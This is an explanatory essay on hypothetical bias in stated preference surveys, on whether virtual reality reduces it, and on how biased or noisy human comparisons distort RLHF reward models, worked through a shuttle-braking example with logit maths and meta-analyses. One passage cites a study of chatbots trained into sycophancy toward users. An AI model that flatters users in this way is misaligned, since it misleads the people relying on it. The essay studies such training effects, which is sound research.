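# Virtual reality and hypothetical bias in learning public preferences about AI behaviour

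## Hypothetical questions, virtual reality and learning values from people

Researchers who want to know how an AI system should behave usually describe a situation to people and ask what the system should do. Respondents rarely have to live with the result. Economists have asked the public hypothetical questions for decades, often to value things that no one sells. They have found that people's choices in an imagined situation often differ from the ones they make when the choices have real consequences for them, a difference known as hypothetical bias. One proposed remedy is virtual reality, which surrounds a person with a computer-generated scene in place of a written description. Economists have tried it with everyday goods such as yogurt, but no published study appears to have used it to ask people about AI behaviour and then shown that their answers led to a better AI system.

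Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of an automated shuttle carrying passengers through a town centre. The shuttle can brake hard, which jolts the passengers but leaves the pedestrian a wide margin, or brake gently, which is smoother for the passengers but leaves a narrower margin. Nobody gets hurt either way. No traffic code settles how much jolting an extra metre of margin is worth, so the developer will want to ask people. But someone asked on a sofa may give a different answer than they would while standing in the shuttle's aisle with a cup of coffee, or while standing in the road.

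### Stated and revealed preferences

In *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, Carson and Czajkowski distinguish revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices in actual markets, from stated preferences, which they infer from choices in a survey. For example, a planner who counts the drivers paying a toll to save ten minutes is collecting revealed preference data, while one who asks drivers whether they would pay a toll on a road that doesn't exist yet is collecting stated preference data.

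Surveys are useful where there is no market. For example, people may value a stretch of coast they will never visit, and their purchases and trips won't reflect that value. A similar problem arises with the shuttle. A running service might lose passengers who dislike hard braking, which would be a kind of revealed preference data. But pedestrians don't buy tickets, so ticket sales wouldn't reflect their side of the trade-off.

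The most direct survey method is contingent valuation. As the Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification* describes it, researchers give respondents a detailed account of a resource, its current condition, a hypothetical improvement and a way of paying for it. They then ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for the improvement. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, economists used such a survey to put a dollar value on the lost wildlife. The method is still controversial after thousands of studies, according to the OECD. Jerry Hausman, an economist and long-time critic, called it "hopeless" in 2012. His complaints include hypothetical bias and insensitivity to scope, meaning that respondents offer much the same sum for a small amount of a good as for a large one.

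In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few attributes, and the analyst infers from their choices how much weight each attribute carries. Respondents never have to name a sum. In *On the Use of Virtual Reality in Mitigating Hypothetical Bias*, Fang, Nayga and colleagues (2020) offered people on an American campus a light strawberry yogurt, an original one, or neither, at prices between $1.65 and $4.50 for a four-pack. Each participant chose four times, with different prices. Someone who stops choosing the light yogurt once it costs a dollar more than the original has shown roughly what "light" is worth to them, at least hypothetically. For the shuttle, the attributes might be metres of margin, force of braking and seconds of delay. No price is necessary, since the result can be how much harder braking people would accept for an extra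 metre of margin. The statistical model also contains a scale parameter, which measures how consistently the choices follow the estimated preferences; a higher value means less randomness.

Fang and colleagues also needed choices with consequences to compare with the hypothetical ones, so they told some groups in advance that one of the four choices, drawn at random, would be binding. Anyone who had picked a yogurt in that round had to buy it at the listed price.

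### What hypothetical bias is

The idea of hypothetical bias goes back to 1981, when Schulze, d'Arge and Brookshire described it as "the potential error induced by not confronting the individual with an actual situation" (quoted by Fang and colleagues). That definition doesn't mention money, but some later ones do. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) collected about thirty definitions and found that many fit only one measure, usually willingness to pay, or assume that people overstate. People often overstate what they would pay for goods, by a factor of between 1.2 and about 3 in the meta-analyses, but transport studies tend to find that they understate what they would pay to save travel time.

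Haghani and colleagues define hypothetical bias as any deviation, in whatever measure the researcher has chosen, that arises from collecting choices in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. They rank settings on five levels of realism, from online surveys at the bottom to records of natural behaviour, such as data from mobile phone networks, at the top. A driving simulator in which participants sit through the delays and pay real tolls is only one level above the survey.

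Hypothetical bias is best defined here as the systematic difference between choices made without consequences and the same choices made with real consequences. Under this definition, answers given in a virtual reality headset are also hypothetical and need to be checked against real choices. A looser definition requires only that the benchmark be more realistic than a text question. A virtual street would then qualify, and any gap between text and headset answers would count as bias in the text answers. This comes close to assuming that virtual reality remedies the bias.

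Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that the usual comparison of an outcome under real and hypothetical stakes doesn't identify the biases that matter in most modern experiments. These experiments typically measure the effect of some change, and hypothetical stakes can alter that effect without altering the average outcome. For example, people might choose hard braking equally often with and without real consequences, but learning that the pedestrian is a child might affect their choices quite differently in the two conditions.

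### Missing consequences and missing detail

Many economists attribute the bias to the absence of consequences, which Haghani and colleagues divide into two parts. First, respondents who will pay nothing have little reason to think about their budget or make an effort. Second, those who suspect that the survey only serves a researcher's curiosity have little reason to care about the result. Economists call the belief that one's answers may affect what happens "consequentiality". When nobody has to pay, people can also misreport on purpose, for example by rejecting every toll road in a survey to keep tolls low, or they can choose whatever makes them look generous. The shuttle question makes it easy to look generous, because respondents face no consequences for telling an interviewer that passengers should put up with a jolt for a stranger's sake.

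The realism critique is instead that people cannot judge well what they must imagine from a table of attributes. Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, list what earlier choice experiments had asked respondents to weigh, including hectares of teatree woodland, changes in the population of wild geese, and metres of dry stone wall restored per kilometre. A person can see that 40 hectares is more than 30 and still have no idea what the difference is worth. Bateman and colleagues say that such numbers lack "evaluability". They expect respondents to make larger and more frequent errors of judgement as a result, and to fall back on rules of thumb, above all a strong preference for avoiding losses.

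Changing only how information is presented can greatly affect how well people choose. In one study that Bateman and colleagues cite, people looking for the best health insurance plan in an array of satisfaction ratings chose an inferior plan 45% of the time. Adding visual information cut that to 16%. Unlike that task, the shuttle question has no right answer, so a researcher can't count mistakes and needs another sign that the answers have improved.

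People who are calm also misjudge what they will want when they are frightened, hungry or in a hurry. Psychologists call this the hot–cold empathy gap. Haghani and colleagues suspect that it may be the most prominent cause of the bias that remains once a survey has consequences, especially for things respondents have never tried, such as self-driving vehicles. They suggest surveying people right after a test drive in an autonomous vehicle and comparing their answers with a control group's. They also see a use for driving simulators and virtual reality, particularly where no one can make the choice financially binding.

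These explanations call for different remedies. If people answer carelessly because nothing is at stake, showing them the situation in more detail won't make them careful. Buljat (2022), in *Environmental policy and immersive technologies*, warns that virtual scenes can make valuations more coherent without closing the gap between hypothetical and actual payments, and recommends having people make real financial decisions after the virtual experience. Virtual reality therefore seems to supply missing detail, but it can substitute for missing consequences only to the extent that people react as if the events were really happening.

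### Immersion, presence and the two kinds of "virtual reality"

Researchers use "presence" to mean the user's feeling of being in the virtual scene, and "immersion" to mean the degree to which the equipment surrounds the senses. In *Decision Making in Virtual Reality*, Domurat describes an experiment in which people wearing headsets stood at the edge of a virtual twenty-foot drop in the floor of an ordinary room. Their hearts sped up even though they knew the drop was virtual. Domurat follows a common division of presence into the sense of being in the place and the sense that the events are happening, and thinks the second decides whether people fully engage with their choices. A raised pulse is encouraging, but it doesn't show how people would choose, and some participants treat a virtual task as a game.

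Older papers use "virtual reality" for displays that would not be called that today. Bateman and colleagues built a virtual coast that ran on ordinary PCs. Their software let viewers fly freely over the landscape, but the researchers fixed the flight paths in advance because free exploration would have led people to spend very different amounts of time on each choice. As a result, the experience was more like watching a film than visiting a place. Buljat calls 3D scenes on a screen "low-immersive" and reserves "high-immersive" for special equipment such as headsets and rooms with projections on the walls. Seven of the eight environmental experiments in Buljat's table used a flat screen. Domurat says that findings from desktop displays should not be presented as findings about headsets, or the reverse. A claim that virtual reality improved people's choices is therefore hard to interpret without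 knowing what display the participants used.

Not every decision calls for a headset. Domurat thinks one is worth using when the decision depends on the surrounding space, on the body and viewpoint of the person acting, on emotions that the situation itself arouses, or on other people. A choice between two lotteries described in numbers involves none of these, so a screen is enough. The shuttle involves all four, because the margin is a distance in space, the jolt affects the body, a near miss is frightening, and the pedestrian is another person.

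However, a headset can show the gap to the pedestrian closing, but it cannot throw anyone against a handrail. The danger to the pedestrian would become vivid while the danger to the passenger stayed largely imaginary, and this difference might bias answers towards hard braking. A moving platform that simulated the braking would help.

### How human comparisons train an AI system

Value learning means using human judgements or behaviour to infer what an AI system should aim for. Developers use it when they can't write the aim down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one, but there is no formula for deciding which is better.

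*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people compare two outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, so that it can score outputs no person has looked at. Finally, they adjust the AI system to earn higher scores while keeping it close to the version they started from. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find them easier than absolute scores and make them more reliably.

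People can also compare behaviour instead of text. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics. For the shuttle, people would watch two clips of the same stop, one with hard braking and one with gentle braking, and pick the one they preferred. After enough comparisons, the reward model could score any way of braking, and the developer would tune the shuttle towards whatever scored best.

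Each of those verdicts is a stated preference, given by a viewer who is not near the shuttle. In spring 2023, behavioural scientists connected stated preference research to AI alignment in the University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, now relies on asking people to evaluate AI output, which makes it a problem of survey design. Decades of stated preference research have found that such answers generally shift with superficial changes to the wording and shift too little when the substance changes. The Stirling piece is short and offers no data from AI training, so it gives reason to worry but doesn't establish how serious the problem is.

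In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot, or answer without having one. They say developers should check whether they have measured a preference at all before deciding how to combine many of them. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the people with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that many simpler comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, probably do reflect stable preferences.

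Inconsistency is a failure of reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements of the same judgement agree. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, in this case the judgement people would make with real consequences. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", so the ratings are consistent but don't measure what the developer intended. Similarly, if a person always says "brake hard" when asked at home but would always say "brake gently" when riding in the vehicle, tests that only repeat or reword the question won't detect this hypothetical bias.

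Better measurement also has limits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If this is right, even a perfect record of which stop people prefer would leave out part of what they value, such as their reasons for thinking a pedestrian is owed more room.

### Three questions

The question of whether virtual reality would give developers better data for training AI involves three separate questions, and answering yes to one doesn't mean the answer to the next is also yes.

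1. Does virtual reality reduce hypothetical bias? To find out, researchers need binding choices to compare with, which they can arrange for yogurt.
2. Does any reduction carry over to judgements about AI behaviour? The person who buys a yogurt also pays for it and eats it. The shuttle's wide margin benefits someone other than the passengers who bear the jolt, and nobody can ethically make the choice binding by sending a real pedestrian into the road.
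3. Does training on those judgements produce a better system? Headset sessions take equipment and supervision, so a fixed budget probably buys fewer comparisons, and a reward model may lose more from the smaller number than it gains from their quality. "Better" also needs a standard from outside the training data, such as what passengers and pedestrians think of the shuttle once they have met it on the street.

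## Theory: how biased and noisy answers affect a learned reward

Survey answers can mislead a developer by being noisy or biased. Noisy answers vary randomly, so someone who favours hard braking today may favour gentle braking tomorrow. Biased answers are off in a consistent direction, and asking more people the same question doesn't correct this. Economists model choice experiments with an equation that treats noise and bias separately, and the reward models that developers train on human comparisons use the same equation.

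### From random utility to the reward model

Suppose a person attaches a value to each option. Economists call these values utilities, and AI researchers call them rewards. In the shuttle example, option A is hard braking, with value rA, and option B is gentle braking, with value rB. When the person chooses, things the researcher can't observe, such as a misread question or the memory of a rough bus ride that morning, add a small positive or negative disturbance to each value. The person picks A if rA plus its disturbance is larger than rB plus its disturbance. Economists call this a random utility model.

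They usually assume that the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that keeps the algebra simple. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago handout, works through the integral. Write d for the gap rA − rB and s for the scale parameter:

1. Suppose A's disturbance happens to be x. The person picks A if B's disturbance is smaller than d + x, which has probability exp(−exp(−s(d + x))).
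2. To average over every possible x, substitute t = exp(−sx). The average becomes the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−sd))) for t from zero to infinity.
3. The integral of exp(−ct) over that range is 1/c, which gives the logit rule.

**P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(rA − rB)))**

If the two rewards are equal, the person picks each option with probability 50%. If they differ, the scale parameter s determines how reliably the person picks the better option. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that as s approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely, and as s grows without limit, the person always picks the option with the higher value. The variance of each disturbance is π²/(6s²), according to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, so doubling s cuts it to a quarter. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person who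 picks the better of two options 90% of the time picks it only 75% of the time if s halves.

Reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is pi/(pi + pj). Developers commonly write each strength as exp(r), as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(ri) gives the logit rule with s equal to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the reward model's formula as a binary logit. To train the model, developers adjust it to give the choices people made the highest possible probability. The same equation can therefore be fitted to a person's choices between clips of the shuttle or a shopper's choices between yogurts.

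That equation depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both doesn't change its result, so the comparisons can't show whether people find both stops acceptable or both appalling.

### What choices reveal about the scale

The equation multiplies the gap by s, and analysts can estimate only the product from people's choices. If 73.1% of answers favour hard braking, the product is 1.0. The gap could be 1.0 with s at 1, or 0.5 with s at 2. Analysts usually set s to 1, so the estimated rewards include the effect of the scale, but Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, explained to marketing researchers, who were generally unaware of it, that the unit of utility in such a model shrinks as the noise grows. Someone who compares raw coefficients from a written survey with those from a headset may mistake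 a difference in noise for a difference in what people want.

Ratios of coefficients avoid the problem because s multiplies both coefficients and cancels. Suppose hard braking leaves the pedestrian one more metre than gentle braking but slows the shuttle by an extra 2 metres per second squared (m/s²). All the shuttle numbers are illustrative. When the choice has real consequences, each extra metre adds 0.5 to the reward and each extra m/s² subtracts 0.5. The reward for hard braking minus that for gentle braking is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so people lean towards gentle braking, and a metre of margin is worth 1 m/s² of harder braking to them. If another format doubles s, the analyst estimates coefficients of 1.0 and −1.0 instead, but their ratio is unchanged. Willingness to pay is also unchanged, because *Utility Models in the Preference & WTP Space* defines it as an attribute's coefficient divided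 by the negative of the price coefficient.

Bias doesn't cancel when one coefficient is divided by another. If people with nothing at stake give a metre a weight of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the ratio rises to 3 m/s². This suggests a way to tell bias from noise, although a single yes-or-no question isn't enough. A format that changes only the noise multiplies every coefficient by the same factor and leaves the ratios unchanged, while a format that changes what people appear to want will usually change the ratios.

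Pooling answers from different formats is riskier, because s doesn't cancel when the two weights being compared come from different formats. Suppose people care as much about ten seconds of delay as about a metre of margin. The developer asks about margins in a headset, where s is 2, and about delays in writing, where s is 1. A reward model fitted with one scale for all the data will give the metre twice the weight of the ten seconds. The shuttle would then delay its passengers by twenty seconds to gain a metre, when people would accept only ten.

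The developer could put some identical questions in both formats and estimate their relative scale. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a model for groups that share preferences and differ only in noise. But a headset might also change the preferences people express, and Davis and colleagues cite a warning that even models that allow both preferences and noise to differ may fail to separate the two. Hess and Train (2017) add that the estimated scale in many such models captures any correlation in the data. For instance, if people who care a lot about margins also tend to care a lot about jolts, the analyst may mistake that pattern for a difference in how consistently people answer.

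*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) explains that some models in AI research give each source of comparisons its own "trust" parameter, which can be negative for a source that answers backwards. But these models assume that everyone has the same underlying scores. If 37.8% of people choose hard braking when the consequences are real and 62.2% choose it when they are hypothetical, such a model could fit both figures by treating one group as answering backwards, when the actual cause is hypothetical bias.

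In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) let the noise vary between prompts when training a language model. Many preference datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, which isn't enough to estimate each prompt's noise separately. They therefore estimate the noise with one function fitted across all prompts, using people's ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer. On 400 prompts, an automated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a conventionally trained model 68% of the time. The method also corrected for answer length, so the improvement isn't due to the noise adjustment alone, but the result suggests that developers needn't treat every comparison as equally noisy.

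### Higher agreement, wrong majority

With real consequences, the gap in the shuttle example is −0.5 and s is 1, so 37.8% choose hard braking. Suppose hypothetical questions add 1.0 to the gap, perhaps because respondents give up nothing by being generous to the pedestrian. The gap becomes +0.5, and 62.2% choose hard braking. The table shows how virtual reality might change these answers. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent answers both favour hard braking or both favour gentle braking.

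| Setting | Gap | s | Choose hard braking | Expected agreement | Extra braking accepted per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real consequences | −0.5 | 1 | 37.8% | 53% | 1 m/s² |
| Written hypothetical question | +0.5 | 1 | 62.2% | 53% | 3 m/s² |
| Virtual reality doubles s and leaves the bias | +0.5 | 2 | 73.1% | 61% | 3 m/s² |
| Virtual reality halves the bias and leaves s | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 m/s² |
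| Virtual reality doubles s and removes the bias | −0.5 | 2 | 26.9% | 61% | 1 m/s² |

If virtual reality doubles s and leaves the bias unchanged, agreement rises from 53% to 61%, but the majority for the wrong option grows. If it halves the bias instead, agreement falls to 50%, even though the answers are closer to the real choices. Reliability and validity can therefore move in opposite directions. Agreement of 61% also doesn't show which option most people chose, since a large majority for either hard or gentle braking could produce it.

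The missing consequences could also affect both quantities at once. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets the scale as an annotator's level of commitment, with uncommitted annotators labelling at random. A bored respondent with nothing at stake may therefore give noisier and more generous answers. Determining whether a headset raises the scale requires experiments that compare it with text and pictures.

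This arithmetic assumes that everyone has the same rewards. But 62.2% could mean that each person picks hard braking 62.2% of the time, or that 62.2% of people always pick it. Two different people would give the same answer 53% of the time in either case. One person asked twice would give the same answer 53% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. Researchers therefore have to ask the same people twice to measure noise.

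Disagreement between people can also produce pooled answers that no reward model can fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of pooled answers rank the first option above the second, two-thirds rank the second above the third, and two-thirds rank the third above the first. No set of three scores can reproduce this cycle, and it would remain even if each person answered more consistently.

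### What training does with the bias

Collecting more answers reduces noise but not bias. With 10,000 written answers, the developer would estimate the share favouring hard braking at about 62%, give or take one percentage point, but the estimate would still be wrong.

The usual checks may not reveal this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model partly by how well it predicts comparisons that developers kept out of training. On the shuttle question, a model that always predicts hard braking would be right 62.2% of the time with written answers and 73.1% of the time with headset answers that have the same bias and twice the scale, so the headset data would look like an improvement. In both cases, the model would be right about only 37.8% of choices with real consequences.

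Training can then turn a modest majority into almost invariable behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the formula for the best policy when developers penalise the system for drifting from its starting version. The probability of each action is its starting probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, where r is the action's learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.2, a shuttle that starts out braking hard half the time would do so 92% of the time after training on rewards from the written answers. Headset answers with a doubled scale s would push this to 99%, because the reward model absorbs s into the rewards, doubling the learned gap between them. Rewards from real choices would bring it down to 8%. If the headset halves the bias, the shuttle would still brake hard half the time, which is much closer to the 8%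 from real choices than 92% or 99% is. The data with the lowest agreement would then distort the shuttle's behaviour least. The same reasoning would apply to robots trained on preferences given in virtual reality.

The direction of the learned gap therefore matters a great deal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies chatbots that learn to agree with their users, similarly finds that in an idealised model with unlimited data, the sign of the raters' systematic bias determines which way training shifts the chatbot.

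A developer who overestimates people's consistency makes the learned reward worse. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, mainly with simulated people in small navigation tasks. Their "rationality coefficient" corresponds to s. Setting it too high badly damaged the learned reward, far more than setting it too low did. If a developer assumes that people almost never err, a single mistaken choice makes the true reward look extremely unlikely. So it would be a mistake to give headset answers extra weight just because the experience was vivid.

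Ghosal and colleagues estimated the coefficient by telling people which reward to pursue and then checking how well their choices served it. Researchers could do the same in a headset by telling participants that a stop earns one point for each metre of margin and loses one for each m/s² of braking, then asking them to compare stops. Since the rewards are known, the researchers could estimate s from the choices. They couldn't measure hypothetical bias this way, because participants would be pursuing the researchers' goal and not their own.

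Fitting the coefficient doesn't always help when people err systematically. In the simulations, it helped with short-sighted people but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. In a small study with seven real users, it improved learning from demonstrations, which Ghosal and colleagues had made difficult to give. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. This suggests that easy comparisons produce little noise, but it doesn't show whether hypothetical answers are biased.

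### Which judgement should an AI system learn from?

So far, the choice with real consequences has counted as the right answer. Every measure of validity needs a benchmark, which somebody has to choose. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses one score for how often evaluators repeat their own answers and another for how far those answers depart from an expert's. One psychology PhD student wrote all the expert answers. A benchmark of real choices draws on more people, but using it still has to be justified.

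The defence is easy to make for yogurt, but a shuttle passenger making a real choice may pick gentle braking out of selfishness. The extra 1.0 that appears when nothing is at stake could then partly reflect a moral judgement that self-interest normally outweighs. For good reasons, we don't usually ask bus passengers to set traffic rules while the bus is braking.

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued against treating people's actual choices as authoritative. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that behaviour provides reliable information only about choices people actually face, and is at best a weak proxy for goods such as happiness or autonomy. It can also reflect entrenched discrimination, which an AI system would then learn. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, contrasts the preferences revealed by behaviour with ideal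 preferences, which people would have if they were rational and informed. People may act against their values because their circumstances leave them little choice, or because they have adapted their wishes to what they can get. On this view, the gap between what people say and what they do exists partly because their actions don't reflect their values.

Emotion raises a similar worry. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels, and whether that distortion persists in the reward model. Virtual reality is meant to change people's state. Someone who has just seen a shuttle stop inches from a pedestrian might demand the hardest possible braking in the next ten scenes, even when the pedestrian is far away. If that person would reject those answers an hour later, a developer seems to have little reason to prefer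 them.

But people may answer a hypothetical question in a few seconds, without considering it carefully. Feelings can also inform a judgement. Someone who has been thrown against a handrail knows something about hard braking that a table of attributes doesn't convey, and the fright of a near miss is one of the harms that a wider safety margin prevents. The hot–cold empathy gap is a reason to distrust calm predictions as well as panicked choices.

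Someone also has to decide which preferences to discount. Economists and philosophers have proposed "laundered" preferences, which are corrected for biases, and welfare measures that leave out choices made under addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) observes that each such correction relies on a norm from outside the preferences themselves. A researcher who is free to dismiss some choices as selfish and others as emotional could justify almost any way of braking, though real choices at least limit that freedom.

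The most promising answer is to have people make choices that will affect them without knowing which option favors them. A town could let residents choose a binding rule for its shuttles before they know whether they will mostly ride or walk. Residents could also experience both positions in a headset, then take it off and think before deciding. They would keep what they learned from the experience, and the fright would have time to wear off. This approach would still leave out visitors, children and anyone else without a vote.

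Until someone collects data like that, choices with real consequences are better used to check for careless or flattering answers than to decide how an AI system should behave. Suppose that, after careful thought, people would settle on a gap of +0.3, which corresponds to 57% choosing hard braking. The written answers, at +0.5, are then closer to that value than the headset answers, at zero, so halving the hypothetical bias would make the training data worse. A developer should therefore state which judgement the system should learn from before claiming that a new format improves the data.

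A deeper objection is that preferences of any kind are the wrong target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces developers' practice of substituting preferences for values to revealed preference theory, which it says AI researchers have largely adopted without considering alternatives. Preferences leave out people's reasons, which can matter when circumstances change. Two people may both choose hard braking, one because pedestrians are entitled to room and the other because the operator might get sued. Their data are identical, but if the shuttle enters a private site where nobody can sue, only the first person's reason still supports braking hard.

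Philosophers distinguish "thin" evaluative concepts such as "good" from "thick" ones such as "cruel" or "honest", which describe as well as evaluate. Li reports proposals to give AI systems similarly thick values, with some account of what justifies them. Such values might help the shuttle on the private site, but *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that models of them are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

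*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an AI system instead with normative standards that suit its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. For the shuttle, a natural starting point is what we expect of a careful bus driver, who would brake for a pedestrian even if every passenger preferred otherwise.

This criticism is right that a majority of comparisons can't by itself make a way of braking acceptable. The comparisons are still useful, because "drive carefully" doesn't specify how many metres to leave. People negotiating a standard would still want to know how much jolting passengers accept for an extra metre, and biased answers would mislead them just as they would distort a reward model. They would also want to know the reasons for those answers, so a study in virtual reality should ask passengers to explain their choices.

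## Research syntheses: how far hypothetical choices differ from real ones

The size and direction of hypothetical bias determine how badly hypothetical answers mislead a developer. Nobody appears to have measured either for AI behaviour. Economists have measured both many times for things people can buy or donate to, usually by asking one group what they would pay and charging another group real money. Several teams have combined the results statistically in meta-analyses.

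### How much people overstate

Most of these analyses divide the average amount people say they would pay by the average amount they actually pay, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. In 2001 List and Gallet pooled 29 studies and put the average ratio at about 3. They also found more bias when people said how much they would accept to give something up than when they said how much they would pay to get it.

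*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) showed that this difference between accepting and paying rested on very little data. Only eight of List and Gallet's observations concerned accepting money. Two of these came from a single study, and their ratios were at least 17 times the average of the others. That study also used different methods for the hypothetical and real questions, so its ratios may partly reflect the change of method.

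Murphy and colleagues analysed only studies that used the same method to measure hypothetical and real values and reported willingness to pay in money. That left 28 studies with 83 ratios of hypothetical to real value. The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. Ten large ratios, averaging 10.3, account for most of the difference; the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues couldn't find anything that the largest ratios had in common. The common belief that people overstate by a factor of two or three therefore doesn't describe the typical result well.

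Larger collections show a similar pattern. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covers 462 ratios of hypothetical to real values from 87 studies, with a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. Penn and Hu (2018) went through more than 500 articles and analysed 131 studies for *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*. Crane (2018) reports that people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent (*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Hu thought the true gap might be larger, because the "real" purchases took place in experiments, where people sometimes know they are being watched.

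The bias also seems to grow with the amount at stake. The simplest equation that Murphy and colleagues fitted predicts that stated amounts are 1.84 times real ones when people say they would pay about $7, and 2.59 times when they say about $27. Some of this increase could be an artefact, because random error that raises a stated amount also raises its ratio to the real one.

Beyond that, the meta-analyses agree on little. Three of the six that Atozou and colleagues compared found less bias for private goods than for public ones, while a 2017 analysis by Foster and Burrows found more. In Atozou and colleagues' own data, the medians were almost identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. The findings conflict partly because researchers tend to use certain methods for certain goods. Murphy and colleagues note that one common type of auction appears only in studies of private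 goods, so an apparent difference between goods may be due to the methods used.

A developer can't correct the shuttle answers by dividing them by 1.4, because the answers aren't sums of money and the bias may be in the opposite direction.

### Where the bias is small, absent or reversed

Most of those ratios come from studies that asked people to name a sum or say whether they would accept a given price. Fewer studies measure hypothetical bias in discrete choice experiments, which are closer to the comparisons used to train reward models. Haghani and colleagues found 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones.

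| Field | Studies | Result | Usual real benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | Little or no bias in 7 | Actual choices by patients, doctors or health authorities |
| Environment | 15 | Mixed | Binding donations |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Strong evidence of bias in 11 | Binding purchases |
| Transport | 14 | Bias in nearly all; none in 2 | Recorded or reported trips, laboratory experiments |

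Overall, nearly twice as many studies found significant bias as found negligible bias. Haghani and colleagues suspect that health studies find less bias because people take questions about their own treatment more seriously than questions about products such as pasta. The health results are encouraging, but the studies' design may partly explain them. All ten compared the same people's hypothetical and real choices, and people try to appear consistent. One environmental study in the review found less bias when the same people made both kinds of choice than when different people made each.

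In transport, the bias often goes the other way, with hypothetical choices understating the value people place on their time. The actual behaviour of drivers on a San Diego motorway with a congestion charge implied a substantially higher value of time than their survey answers did. In a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, the hypothetical value of time was 70% of the real value. The two versions of the experiment differed only in that people in the real one actually waited and the money was real.

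Haghani and colleagues connect this to an experiment in which people could pay to avoid eating something unpleasant, and paid more when the threat was real. Being stuck in traffic is also unpleasant, and people may not realise how much they would pay to escape it until they are in it. On this account, people overstate what they would pay for good things and understate what they would pay to avoid bad ones.

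That makes the direction of the bias hard to predict for the shuttle, because hard braking and near misses are both unpleasant. Someone at home may underestimate how much a jolt would bother them and so accept harder braking than they would on board. But they may also underestimate how frightening a near miss is for the pedestrian and so ask for too little margin. Nothing in the reviews indicates which error is larger.

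What the researcher measures also matters. In many studies, people overstate how likely they are to buy a product but weigh its features much as they do when paying. In an early study of beef steaks, people making hypothetical choices were too ready to buy a steak, but the extra amount they would pay for a better one showed no significant bias. In a donation experiment, the share of people who opted in was three times as high when no money changed hands. A survey asking whether people would ride the shuttle is therefore probably less trustworthy than one asking how much braking they would accept for an extra metre.

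Morally charged choices may be an exception. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, whose work Haghani and colleagues review, measured how people traded money against a contribution to a wildlife campaign and against a voucher for themselves. They found significant hypothetical bias for the campaign and none for the voucher. The shuttle's margin is more like the campaign because it benefits a stranger.

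*Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* (Aoki and Akai, 2022) found almost no bias in how people in Japan chose mandarin oranges. Each participant chose 12 times among three oranges that cost 25, 35 or 45 yen and had carbon footprints of 20, 30 or 40 grams. One group of 104 people bought real oranges in a laboratory, and their choices implied that they would pay 0.53 yen for each gram of carbon avoided. The estimate was 0.52 yen in a hypothetical laboratory survey, 0.54 yen in a hypothetical online survey, and 0.58 yen when the online survey included a warning about hypothetical bias. None of the differences was significant.

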